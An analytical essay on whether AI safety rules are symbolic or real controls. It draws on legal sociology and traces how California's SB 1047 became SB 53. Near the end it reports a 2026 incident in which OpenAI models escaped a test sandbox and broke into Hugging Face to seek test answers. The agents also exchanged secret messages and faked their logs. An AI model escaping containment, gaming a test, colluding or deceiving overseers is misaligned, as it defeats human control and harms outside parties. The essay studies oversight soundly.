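# AI safety laws and voluntary standards: signalling or real control

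## What makes a rule symbolic or instrumental

AI safety rules aim to stop companies that build AI systems from causing serious harm with them, whether by accident, through misuse or because a system acts against its makers' wishes. Most date from the 2020s, and they come from three sources. Legislatures, including those of California, Colorado and the European Union, have passed statutes, which bind every company they cover and which a court or public authority can enforce. Companies make voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law requires, such as to test a new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization publish technical standards, in which committees made up largely of people from the industry concerned specify requirements or methods for a product or process.

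Suppose a legislature passes an AI safety law, and a year later nobody can say whether any company behaves differently. The companies have published the documents it requires, but they published similar ones before. No company has paid a fine, which could mean that they all comply or that nobody checks. These facts don't show whether the law controlled the companies or served mainly to signal to worried voters that somebody had dealt with the matter.

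Sociologists of law call a rule instrumental if it changes the conduct it addresses, through duties, detection and consequences. A symbolic rule has little effect on that conduct and mainly expresses a position or reassures an audience. Most rules do some of both, so the terms describe the ends of a scale.

### Where the distinction comes from

The distinction owes much to a study of domestic servants. In 1948 the Norwegian parliament passed a Housemaid Law that limited the working day, required extra pay for overtime and guaranteed regular time off. Vilhelm Aubert, a founder of Norwegian legal sociology, then worked with Torstein Eckhoff and Knut Sveri to interview housemaids and the housewives who employed them. The three published their results in 1952. Neither group knew much about the law, many households broke it, and the interviews gave little evidence that the law itself had changed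 how maids worked.

This was not very surprising, since enforcement depended in practice on a maid being willing to complain about a woman in whose house she often lived. Aubert returned to the case in a 1966 article and asked why a parliament would pass such a law. His answer was that reformers got a text recognising the housemaid as a worker with rights, while opponents got enforcement so weak that households could carry on as before. He noticed that speakers in the debate praised the law as an important reform and also described it as a mere record of what decent households already did. Those claims are hard to reconcile, but one can see how they helped to build a majority.

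In *Kriminalisering og moralpåvirkning i den næringsrettslige lovgivning*, Aubert reported on a small survey of Oslo businesses about price controls and rationing, and asked more broadly what happens when lawmakers try to regulate new kinds of conduct on which moral opinion isn't settled. AI safety law is in much the same position, because people don't grow up with a view on how much testing a language model needs in the way they grow up knowing that theft is wrong.

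The American political scientist Murray Edelman turned the pattern into a general theory, first in a 1960 article and then in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964). He argued that the people affected by a regulatory law are unequally organised. A regulated industry has few members, each with a great deal at stake, and employs people to read the small print and attend the agency's hearings, while the public has millions of members with small stakes and little time. So the industry bargains for tangible benefits, such as an exemption or a lenient regulator, while the public sees the title of the act and the signing ceremony and concludes that the danger is under control. Edelman called this symbolic reassurance, meaning that enacting a rule calms a worried public whatever the rule then does. His evidence came largely from American antitrust and utility regulation, where he thought that the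 laws had fallen far short of their stated aims and that the supposed beneficiaries had hardly protested.

The sociologist Joseph Gusfield took a more positive view of symbols in *Symbolic Crusade* (1963), a study of the American temperance movement, whose supporters were largely small-town Protestants. They saw a constitutional ban on alcohol as a sign that the nation stood for their way of life, even while people in the cities went on drinking. Gusfield later distinguished law's instrumental function, which works through enforcement, from its symbolic function, which publicly affirms a norm and needs no enforcement (legal scholars now speak of law's expressive function). Gusfield's account conflicts with Edelman's, in which the public receives a substitute for what it wanted, because the temperance campaigners wanted the public affirmation itself and got it.

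Edelman's account seems more worrying for AI safety, because the people these laws should protect presumably want protection from accidents and misuse, and affirming that AI ought to be safe will not give them that.

### Motive, design and effect

Calling a law "just for show" can be a claim about motive (lawmakers never intended it to work), design (its text lacks the means to work) or effect (it has not changed anything). These claims need different evidence, and each can be true while the others are false.

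Some definitions of symbolic law include the legislators' motives. *Symbolic Legislation Under Judicial Control* defines symbolic laws as containing an element of deception, since their stated purposes are unachievable and their real purposes stay hidden. Anyone who uses this definition to call a law symbolic has to show what purpose the legislators were hiding.

A legislature's motive is very hard to establish because members can vote for the same text for different reasons. One member may vote for an AI bill because she fears a catastrophe, another because the bill polls well, and a third because he expects something stricter if it fails. Their speeches are poor evidence of their motives, since a member whose real reason would look bad has an incentive to give a better one.

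The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 may show that a provision proposed in bad faith can still have a large effect. Howard Smith, a Virginia congressman who opposed the bill, moved to add "sex" to its list of forbidden grounds for discrimination in employment. Historians still disagree about whether he hoped to sink the bill or meant the amendment sincerely, but it became law and has bound American employers ever since.

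Motive does show in one special case, when legislators introduce bills they know have no prospect of passing. *Virtue Signaling* (Gibbs and Cameron, 2020) models these bills, termed message legislation, as a way for legislators to show voters that they share their preferences. In the model, such bills are most common when legislation is highly visible, voters strongly dislike the status quo, incumbents face a strong primary challenger and a non-viable bill takes few resources to produce. Less obviously, they are also common when a viable law is likely to be passable later. But motive can be inferred only because the bills have no chance of passing. Once a law has passed, the record doesn't show whether its supporters were sincere or cynical.

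In *Symbolische Umweltgesetzgebung*, the German social scientist Jens Newig (2003) assessed three German environmental laws in a way that considers politics without relying entirely on hidden intentions. He judged separately how effective each law was likely to be for its stated goal, given what people could foresee when they passed it, and how useful it was likely to be to politicians, mainly by relieving the pressure on them to act and by winning approval. He calls a law symbolic when its likely effectiveness is low and its likely usefulness to politicians is high. To judge effectiveness, he examined whether the provisions matched the stated goal, whether they were suited to reaching it, whether anyone could enforce them and whether people were likely to obey. He also used documents and interviews with politicians and officials to learn what they had expected.

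Crossing the two dimensions gives four combinations. The German examples below are Newig's own cases.

| | Very useful to politicians | Of little use to politicians |
|---|---|---|
| **Effective for the stated goal** | German Ordinance on Large Combustion Plants (1983), which made power stations clean their exhaust gases amid public alarm over dying forests | British plug regulations (1994), which require sellers to supply household appliances with a plug already fitted |
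| **Ineffective for the stated goal** | German Summer Smog Act (1995), which provided for driving bans on days of high ozone but exempted a great many drivers | Colorado's old ban on adultery, which carried no criminal penalty and which the state repealed in 2013 |

People tend to forget the top left cell. Politicians gained from the combustion plant ordinance, but sulphur emissions also fell steeply, so evidence that a law helped its sponsors is not evidence that it failed.

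The Smog Act is the clearest symbolic case. Ozone forms from exhaust gases in strong sunlight and damages the lungs. In a 1993 poll by the Emnid institute, 72 per cent of Germans favoured a traffic ban in large cities once ozone passed certain limits, and in another poll 86 per cent favoured speed limits during summer smog. The car industry opposed even temporary speed limits because it feared they would set a precedent for a general motorway limit. After the Act passed, press coverage of smog fell much faster than coverage of environmental problems usually does. Edelman's theory predicts this drop, but one law is weak evidence, and coverage may have fallen simply because smog is a summer topic.

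Newig (2007), in *Symbolic Environmental Legislation and Societal Self-Deception*, suggests that symbolic laws reflect some willingness among citizens to be deceived. The polls seem to count against this, since large majorities had asked for more than they got. But respondents could tell a pollster they would accept a driving ban without having to give up driving.

Newig's remaining case shows why a law's motive and effect should be judged separately. A 1994 German act gave avoiding waste priority over recycling and disposal. It achieved almost as little as the Smog Act, but Newig counted it as less symbolic because the politicians who made it had believed in it. Their sincerity matters when judging them, but it did not change the amount of waste.

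Newig's hypotheses include that symbolic laws are more likely when a remedy costs more than it yields, when the problem is complicated, and when a law addresses a large and varied group. These may help explain why one country produced both the combustion ordinance and the Smog Act. The combustion ordinance applied to a limited number of plant operators, and it benefited farmers and forest owners, who were well organised. The Smog Act would have had to restrain millions of motorists. By these criteria, AI safety rules could turn out either symbolic or instrumental. Very few companies train the most capable models, which should make an instrumental rule easier to achieve. But the subject is so technical that hardly any voter can tell a strong provision from a weak one, and the possible victims of a future accident are not organised as the farmers and forest owners were.

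Newig would prefer to drop the word "instrumental", because calming voters is also an instrument for a politician. His objection is fair, but the word is standard in the field and does no harm as long as it refers to the conduct that the rule addresses.

### Six tests

Because motive is hard to prove, it is better to judge a rule by its design, which anyone can read, and its effect, which people can sometimes measure. Six questions cover most of what to check, and they overlap with Newig's indicators.

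1. **Does the trigger catch the conduct of concern?** The trigger is the definition or threshold that decides whether a duty applies to a given company, model or event. A law on "powerful" AI models with a threshold above every existing model binds nobody.

2. **Can anyone detect a breach?** The Norwegian housemaid worked behind a private front door. AI companies train and test their models on their own premises, and outsiders learn mostly what the companies choose to publish.

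3. **Does a breach cost more than compliance?** Let *C* be what a company saves by breaking the rule, *F* the loss if it is caught (lost business included) and *p* the probability of that. Breaking the rule pays whenever *C* is larger than *p* × *F*. With a loss of $1 million and a one in ten chance of suffering it, the expected cost is $100,000, and a company that saves $5 million by skipping its safety tests comes out far ahead.

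4. **Is there staff and money?** Somebody has to read the reports that companies file, and has to understand them well enough to notice what is missing.

5. **Does the rule survive its effective date?** Many laws start to apply a year or more after they pass, by which time the press has moved on and the industry has not. A legislature can delay or repeal the law in the interval. It can also hollow it out, which means leaving the rule in force by name while removing the duties, powers or resources that gave it effect.

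6. **Does conduct change?** The comparison here is with what companies would have done anyway. If the Norwegian speakers were right that decent households already kept the rules, then obedience in those households was no achievement of the law. A change on paper is not enough either, since an organisation's written policy and its practice can come apart, a gap that organisational sociologists call decoupling.

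The last question matters most, but it takes the longest to answer. Anyone can examine the trigger, the means of detection and the penalty on the day a law passes, while budgets and amendments take a year or two to appear. Evidence on conduct may take much longer, and for rare disasters it may never be good. AI laws are so new that most judgements about them will have to rely on the earlier questions.

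A rule also seems to need to pass every test, because a strong result on one doesn't make up for a weak result on another. An enormous fine has no effect on a company that falls outside the definition, or on one whose breach nobody will ever notice. The third test is perhaps the least reliable sign of failure, because companies also obey laws out of habit or conviction, or because their lawyers insist. A small expected penalty is therefore a reason to suspect that a rule is ineffective, but it isn't proof.

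The same questions apply, with some adjustment, to voluntary commitments and technical standards. A company that breaks its own promise pays no fine, but it may lose customers or staff. It can also rewrite the promise, so survival is a harder test for a commitment than for a statute.

### When a law is too strict to apply

In *The Pathology of Symbolic Legislation* (1990), John Dwyer, an American law professor, argued that harsh language in a law does not show that the legislature is serious. His case was section 112 of the US Clean Air Act. In 1970 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to list hazardous air pollutants, meaning substances likely to raise deaths or serious illness, and then quickly set emission standards that protected public health with an ample margin of safety. The section did not mention cost. Scientists know of no safe dose for many substances that cause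 cancer, so read literally, the section required zero emissions of them, which in some industries would have meant closing the plants.

The EPA was never likely to do that, and the trigger let it avoid having to. Its duties began only when it listed a substance, and it decided which ones to list. *The Trial of Hazardous Air Pollution Regulation* recounts that in sixteen years the agency listed only a handful of pollutants and was slow to regulate even those. Dwyer blamed Congress, whose members had taken the credit for promising health regardless of cost and had left the agency to choose between ruinous standards and inaction. Environmental groups themselves eventually offered to accept standards based on the best available technology if the EPA would list many more chemicals.

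In *Defending Overstatement*, Giovinazzo (2006) disagrees with Dwyer's conclusion. He accepts that nobody can carry out the Clean Air Act as written, but argues that Congress made it impossible on purpose. In his account, Congress expected industry to resist and the EPA to stall, so it wrote a law that ruled out cost and scientific uncertainty as excuses in advance. He calls this a "thumb on the scale" for cleaner air. If he is right, an overstated law can be both symbolic and instrumental.

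His main example is section 109, under which the EPA sets national limits for common pollutants such as ozone. It must base them on health alone, even though ozone, too, appears to have no safe level. In 1997 the agency tightened the ozone limit from 0.12 parts per million (averaged over one hour) to 0.08 (averaged over eight). Truckers and other industries sued, arguing that an agency that really ignored cost would have had to choose zero. Giovinazzo thinks they were right about that. But in 2001 the Supreme Court held unanimously, in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations*, that the EPA could not consider cost when setting the limits. The limits stayed above zero, and the law continued to work.

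Dwyer and Giovinazzo are easier to reconcile than they look, because they draw on different sections of the Clean Air Act. Section 109 requires the EPA to review its limits every five years, so the agency has little freedom over whether to begin. The agency and the states consider cost later, when they decide how to meet the limit. Section 112 gave the agency wide freedom over whether to begin but, read literally, almost none afterwards, so it was sensible for a cautious official to list no pollutants. Strict wording seems to help when the regulator has to begin and can take practical concerns into account later.

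Even then, the trigger remains a weak point. In 2003 the EPA announced that carbon dioxide fell outside the Clean Air Act, and a federal appeals court upheld its refusal to regulate in 2005. Giovinazzo treats this as the kind of delay that the Act's language should have prevented. But the language did not prevent it, which is evidence against his argument, and the Supreme Court had to reverse the decision in 2007. His account of the later, practical stage relies on *Chevron* deference, the doctrine that courts should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court overruled that doctrine in 2024.

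Congress abandoned the old section 112 in 1990. It wrote a long list of hazardous pollutants into the statute, so the EPA no longer decided whether to start regulating them. It then told the agency to require the best pollution controls that plants of each type could achieve, and to address any remaining risk later. The new duty was milder on paper but covered far more factories.

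## What was traded away to pass the first frontier AI laws

California replaced an AI safety bill with a milder one in a year, before any duty had taken effect, whereas Congress took twenty years to do the same with its unworkable duty on hazardous air pollutants. On 29 September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic harm from the most capable general-purpose AI models. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same sponsor, the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener. Both bills addressed frontier developers, the few companies that train these models. New York's RAISE Act, on the same subject, had a similar history.

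### How dropping clauses can satisfy everyone

The bargain begins with public alarm about AI. In a survey by the advocacy group TechEquity, 70 per cent of Californians supported strong AI laws, according to the San Francisco Public Press (2025), a local news organisation. Most of them will see a law's title but not its clauses, as Edelman would have expected.

A sponsor who wants to protect these people also needs the governor's signature. If he expects the governor to veto the strong bill, he is choosing between a weak law and no law. He will prefer the weak law as long as it does some good or he can improve it later.

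Companies consider how much each clause would burden them. Publishing a safety framework (a document saying how a developer tests for severe risks and what it will do when it finds them) adds little work for a company that already publishes one. A yearly outside audit is a bigger burden, and a ban on releasing a dangerous model could keep a company's main product off the market. Companies may prefer no law at all, but a light one is worth accepting if it makes a stricter one less likely.

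A governor gets credit for signing a safety law but is blamed if the AI industry moves elsewhere. Newsom (2024), in his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, counted 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies in California, and the Little Hoover Commission, a state watchdog, reported that AI could add more than $400 billion to the state's economy by 2030.

If the negotiators delete the audit and the ban but keep the published framework, the companies save most of the expected cost. The sponsor and the governor can both announce an AI safety law, and most voters never hear of the missing clauses. All the parties prefer this to a veto, so none of them has to act in bad faith. According to Aubert, the Norwegian parliament reached much the same settlement over housemaids. If this explanation is right, the deleted clauses should be those that would cost companies a lot and that few voters would miss.

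### The bill that failed

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps) at a cost of more than $100 million. It aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.

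Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, build a way to shut it down fully and write a safety protocol precise enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed it. Before release, the developer would also have had to test whether the model could cause critical harm. The central clause would have barred developers from releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training and testing, if it posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. A developer could therefore have described its precautions in full and still have broken the law if a court found the remaining risk unreasonable.

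Other clauses provided for oversight of the companies. From 2026 an outside auditor would have examined each developer every year, and a senior officer would have signed a yearly statement of compliance. The state's Attorney General could have demanded the full safety protocol, including the parts redacted from the public version. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident. Contractors as well as employees would have been protected from retaliation for warning the state of a danger. A breach that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have brought a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 per cent for a repeat breach. For a model that cost $100 million to train, those limits come to $10 million and $30 million. A new Board of Frontier Models would have approved changes to the computing threshold.

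At least one clause became stricter before the bill passed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* describes the committee's 2024 amendments, which set the audits to begin in 2028. The version that passed moved the start to 2026.

The Public Press counted 165 companies and organisations that registered opposition to the bill. Newsom gave other reasons for his veto, objecting that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He said smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied stringent standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not the system was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on empirical study of how AI systems were developing. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait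 for a catastrophe, and he called for severe and enforceable consequences for bad actors.

A false sense of security is very close to what Edelman meant by symbolic reassurance, so the governor was in effect calling SB 1047 symbolic. It seems fair to judge the bill he later signed by the same criteria.

### What SB 53 kept and lost

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In June 2025 the group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, with chapters on transparency, reporting harmful incidents and the scope of regulation. People summarise the report's approach as "trust but verify", meaning that companies design and disclose their own precautions and outsiders get some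 means of checking them.

Wiener rebuilt SB 53 around the report. The bill already contained whistleblower protections and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. In July 2025 he added disclosure requirements, and his press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025), presented them as codifying promises that leading developers had already made.

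A week later the bill became stricter. Wiener agreed to yearly outside audits from 2030, a delay meant to give an auditing industry time to grow, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The committee compared developers that assess themselves to students who grade their own exams.

The bill then went to the Appropriations Committee, which decides in private which bills reach the floor. It came out weaker on 29 August, and a second rewrite followed on 5 September. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly's floor analysis, lists thirteen changes.

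| Outcome | Clause | SB 1047 as passed, 2024 | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as passed, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Published safety plan | Required | Required | Required |
| Kept | Computing threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Weakened | Financial threshold for the full duties | Model cost over $100 million to train | Company revenue over $100 million | Company revenue over $500 million |
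| Weakened | Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | As in July, with a narrower definition of an incident |
| Weakened | Maximum penalty for a developer | 10 per cent of the cost of training compute, then 30 per cent | $1 million, then $10 million | $1 million |
| Weakened | Risk assessments of models in internal use | Outcome reported to the Attorney General | Published | Confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services |
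| Weakened | Power to update who the law covers | A state agency, with the new board's approval | Attorney General | Legislature, on the advice of the Department of Technology |
| Dropped | Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Dropped | Ability to shut a model down | Required | Developer discloses whether it has one | Not required |
| Dropped | State access to unredacted safety plans | Yes | No | No |
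| Dropped | Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Dropped | Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | Yes | No |

The companies also gained something new in September, since the final text stops cities and counties from regulating frontier models themselves.

The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, but in the July text the higher figure applied only to a company that knowingly broke the law for at least a second time and created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. The first breach of that kind already had a limit of $1 million. A company that broke the law unknowingly and endangered nobody faced at most $10,000, and on the first occasion it had thirty days to fix the problem. The final text removed the thirty-day period and set a single limit of $1 million, which is much lower for the worst offenders but higher for minor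 ones. The Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) explains that the amount depends on how severe the violation is.

Nobody has publicly claimed responsibility for the September edits. Wiener's communications director told the Public Press that they came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener's office declined to say who had asked for which changes.

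The committee's July analysis reprints a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and technology trade associations. They had asked Wiener to add an intent standard to the ban on misleading statements, simplify three overlapping definitions of risk and limit the Attorney General's power to redefine who was covered. The September text exempts false statements made reasonably and in good faith, merges two of the definitions and removes the Attorney General's power. It also goes further than the letter by dropping protection for contractors. The business groups had objected to defining contractors as employees, but had suggested another term, "covered person", that would protect both. The groups did not get more flexible reporting deadlines or a bill that depended on a model's risk rather than its developer's size. The letter doesn't prove that the groups caused the changes, since other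 people in the discussions may have wanted them too.

The result is hard to reconcile with Newsom's reasons for the veto. He had objected to a focus on the largest models, yet SB 53 kept the vetoed bill's computing threshold and reserved its full duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. His working group had cautioned against thresholds based on developer size, a warning the trade associations quoted to Wiener. Newsom had also asked for severe consequences, but the maximum fine fell.

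SB 53 meets two of his complaints, since it sets no technical standards that could burden harmless uses and should produce evidence for later rules. But the main difference between the two bills is that SB 53 lacks the clauses likely to cost companies most, as the bargaining account predicts.

The other half of the prediction, about what voters notice, is harder to check. In July legislators did make one threshold stricter, lowering the number of deaths or serious injuries that counts as a catastrophe from more than 100 to more than 50. This is perhaps the easiest figure in the bill for an ordinary reader to grasp, but one example does not show that anyone changed it for that reason.

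### New York

New York's legislators passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 with stronger enforcement provisions. It required developers to report an incident within 72 hours, even if the incident had only raised the risk of serious harm, and it let officials read most of what companies had blacked out of their safety plans. Penalties were up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat. The California committee said the act also required outside audits, but its analysis cites an earlier version of the bill than the one New York passed.

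Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended version follows California's text closely and lowers the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept the 72-hour deadline and added an oversight office within its Department of Financial Services.

In both states, the strict version ran into trouble with the governor, who could veto a bill the legislature had already accepted. Wiener made his concessions before SB 53 reached Newsom, and New York's sponsors made theirs after their act had reached Hochul, but the timing made little difference to the outcome.

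### Reassurance or a first step

Edelman would probably have recognised this pattern. When Newsom signed SB 53, he wrote that California was "protecting our residents today". The bill's supporters had described it more modestly. Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that co-sponsored it, wrote with its allies that the duties were minimal compared with what large developers were already doing voluntarily. Anthropic, the only large developer to support the bill publicly, wrote that the bill would formalise practices that Anthropic and many of its competitors already followed, and also that it would have an important impact on safety. Speakers in Norway made the same two claims about the Housemaid Law.

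Anthropic offered a way to reconcile them. Competition might tempt developers to cut back their voluntary safety work, and a legal duty would prevent that. This would be a real effect on conduct, but it would be hard to observe because developers would only be continuing what they already do.

It is harder to show that anyone was deceived. SB 1047's title included the phrase "Safe and Secure Innovation", whereas SB 53 became the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which describes it fairly. Wiener himself told a hearing that the bill was "very light touch", and the floor analysis lists the deletions one by one. Edelman's theory also implies that pressure for regulation should ease once a law has passed, but it did not ease everywhere, since Illinois later enacted a frontier AI law that includes an audit duty.

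Defenders of SB 53 see its mildness as deliberate. They argue that lawmakers face an "evidence dilemma" because AI changes so fast that a detailed rule written today may address the wrong danger, while a legislature that waits for proof may act too late. Developers also know far more about their models than officials do. Defenders therefore think the state should begin by requiring developers to disclose how they manage risk, collecting incident reports and protecting whistleblowers. It can then use what it learns to write stricter rules.

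Thomas Woodside of Secure AI Project calls this "evidence-generating policy". John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, also supports it, arguing in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandatory transparency is the right place to start when a technology changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and colleagues, defends SB 53 on the same grounds, but adds that California still needs to strengthen independent evaluation and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

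This method explains the step from SB 1047 to the July version of SB 53 quite well, but it explains the September changes poorly. A legislature that wants evidence first has a good reason to drop a ban on unreasonable risk, because nobody yet knows how much risk is unreasonable, but that reason doesn't extend to clauses that produce or check evidence. Outside audits, contractors' freedom to speak and published assessments of internal use all belong to the "verify" half of the slogan, and all three were still in the bill in July. In a passage that the Assembly committee quotes, the working group had argued that transparency is not sufficient without other measures and that third-party risk assessment is essential, because developers alone cannot fully understand the risks.

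There are reasons for dropping two of the three clauses. Auditing of AI models is an immature field with few agreed standards, as several people told the working group, though the July bill had already allowed for this by not requiring audits until 2030. Publishing assessments of internal use might help attackers, and the state still receives summaries. Leaving out contractors is hard to justify, since it gives the state fewer people to learn from.

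Starting with transparency also commits a legislature to a second step. From 2027, California's agencies must report annually on incidents and on whether the law's definitions need updating, but only the legislature can act on their findings. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Wiener predicted that audits could return under the next governor and said it was too soon to judge the law. If the legislature never tightens the law, the claim that transparency was only a beginning will look much weaker.

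### What the lobbying shows

Wiener also told the same conference that opposition from companies such as OpenAI is healthy, because it shows that the legislation is "actually doing something". This is a more direct reply to anyone who calls the law symbolic, since companies are unlikely to spend money fighting a rule they expect to ignore.

The argument has some force. Lobbying is worth the money when the law's cost to the company, multiplied by the amount lobbying lowers its chance of passing, is larger than the cost of lobbying. An expensive campaign therefore suggests that the law would cost the company a lot. But that cost includes more than the duties in the text. Suppose that a state law costs $1 million to obey, and that passing it raises the chance of a later $500 million federal rule by 10 percentage points. The company then has $51 million at stake, $50 million of it from a rule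 that does not exist yet, so it would fight the state law hard even if that law changed almost nothing.

Companies do seem to have considered later rules. The trade associations told Wiener that separate whistleblower rules for a single industry would set "a poor precedent". OpenAI asked the governor to treat companies that complied with federal or international frameworks as complying with state law, which suggests it worried about a growing number of separate regimes. Meta launched a super-PAC, a body that can spend unlimited sums on election campaigns, to resist AI regulation. Electing friendlier politicians makes more sense as a way to influence many future bills than as a way to defeat one.

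Wiener's argument also works against him if one compares his two bills. SB 1047 had 165 registered opponents, while the Senate's analysis of SB 53 lists eight. If opposition measures how much companies expect a law to bind them, they expected SB 53 to bind them much less. The comparison is rough, because most of the eight are associations that represent many companies, and the list does not show how much anyone spent. Still, a drop that large is what one would expect after the costliest clauses were removed.

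The opponents' requests are better evidence than their numbers that they expected SB 53 to be enforced. In September the trade associations were still arguing about its details. They called a $1 million fine for a paperwork error excessive and wanted at least sixty days to correct a breach before any penalty. Lobbyists may ask for such things out of habit, but a company that expects no enforcement gains little from a chance to correct breaches.

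## When a law applies: definitions and reporting thresholds

Fines and grace periods matter only if the law applies. Frontier AI laws have one trigger that determines which companies have duties and another that determines which events they must report. Either trigger can leave a law in force but with no practical effect.

### Which companies count

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, defined as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. That total includes later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts about new models, but only large ones must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of the risks from internal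 use.

Revenue also affects penalties. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the nonprofit evaluator METR, quotes a penalty clause that applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller company must still report an incident, but it faces no fine under that clause if it doesn't.

Computing power is a convenient trigger because a company can estimate it before training starts, but it is only a rough guide to danger. Legislatures also set different thresholds. The EU's is 10^25 operations, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 is above the EU's threshold but below California's. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told California legislators in August 2026 that they might need to lower their threshold because less capable models were also doing dangerous things.

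Outsiders also have trouble checking which developers exceed the threshold. SB 53's transparency reports must give a model's release date and languages, but not the computing power used to train it. However, California's Department of Technology must consider in its yearly review whether people other than the developer can verify the definitions.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally block cyberattacks switched off. It confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside link was an internal service that fetched software packages. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models exploited an unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then broke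 into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, apparently to find the test answers.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. Five days later OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

OpenAI gave METR limited access, and METR published its own findings in late August. METR reported that about 1,200 agents (models working through many steps with software tools) had found a shared message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, METR also found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

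### Applying California's definition

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within fifteen days of discovering it. The definition has four clauses, and an event needs to satisfy only one:

1. Somebody gains access to, alters or steals a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs), and this "results in death or bodily injury".
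2. There is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and somebody is injured or killed as a result.
4. A frontier model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" so as to "subvert the controls or monitoring". This must happen "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and the manner of it must be one that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

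The statute's clauses on model weights and loss of control both require an injury, and nobody was hurt. The escape therefore falls under neither clause, though an engineer might well call it a loss of control.

The catastrophe clause depends on the definition of a catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model evading its developer's control. The break-in fits both descriptions, but the known damage was far too small to meet the threshold.

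The remaining clause, deception, is the only one that requires no actual harm. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined its conditions in July and found each one uncertain. They noted that the agents might just have used every available means to solve the task, and that public accounts didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's later findings make this condition much easier to meet, because faking a log is a fairly clear way of deceiving its readers.

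The exception for evaluations probably doesn't apply either. It covers only tests designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, and OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking on set tasks. Arnold and Llerena point out that nobody seems to have planned for an attack on a real company. The exception is therefore narrower than KQED suggested when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

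The hardest condition to judge is "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena argue that almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the possible consequences of its actions, and that an incident with no injuries and limited losses falls far short of mass harm. But SB 53 lists autonomous cyberattacks and evasion of control as routes to catastrophe, and models did both outside a laboratory in this incident. Either reading is reasonable, because the statute sets no threshold for a material increase and no baseline for measuring it.

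The developer has to make this judgement first, much as the EPA once decided which pollutants to put on its own list. It may have to do so before investigating. Arnold and Llerena object that a reporting duty should produce information about risk, whereas this one applies only once somebody can show that the risk has increased.

Anthropic's incidents show how much the reporting duty depends on deception. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its models had entered real organisations' systems. Guru explained that the models had not broken out of a sandbox, because an outside evaluator had left internet access open by mistake. With no control to subvert, the deception clause would be very hard to apply, even though models had again broken into real systems. One of the models was also not a frontier model, and SB 53 encourages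 but does not require developers to report incidents involving non-frontier models.

### The hearing of 10 August

Two California Assembly committees held a joint hearing on AI and cybersecurity on 10 August 2026, before METR published its findings. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026) provides a transcript. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, described a secure portal the state had opened for reports under SB 53. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked whether the state had received any.

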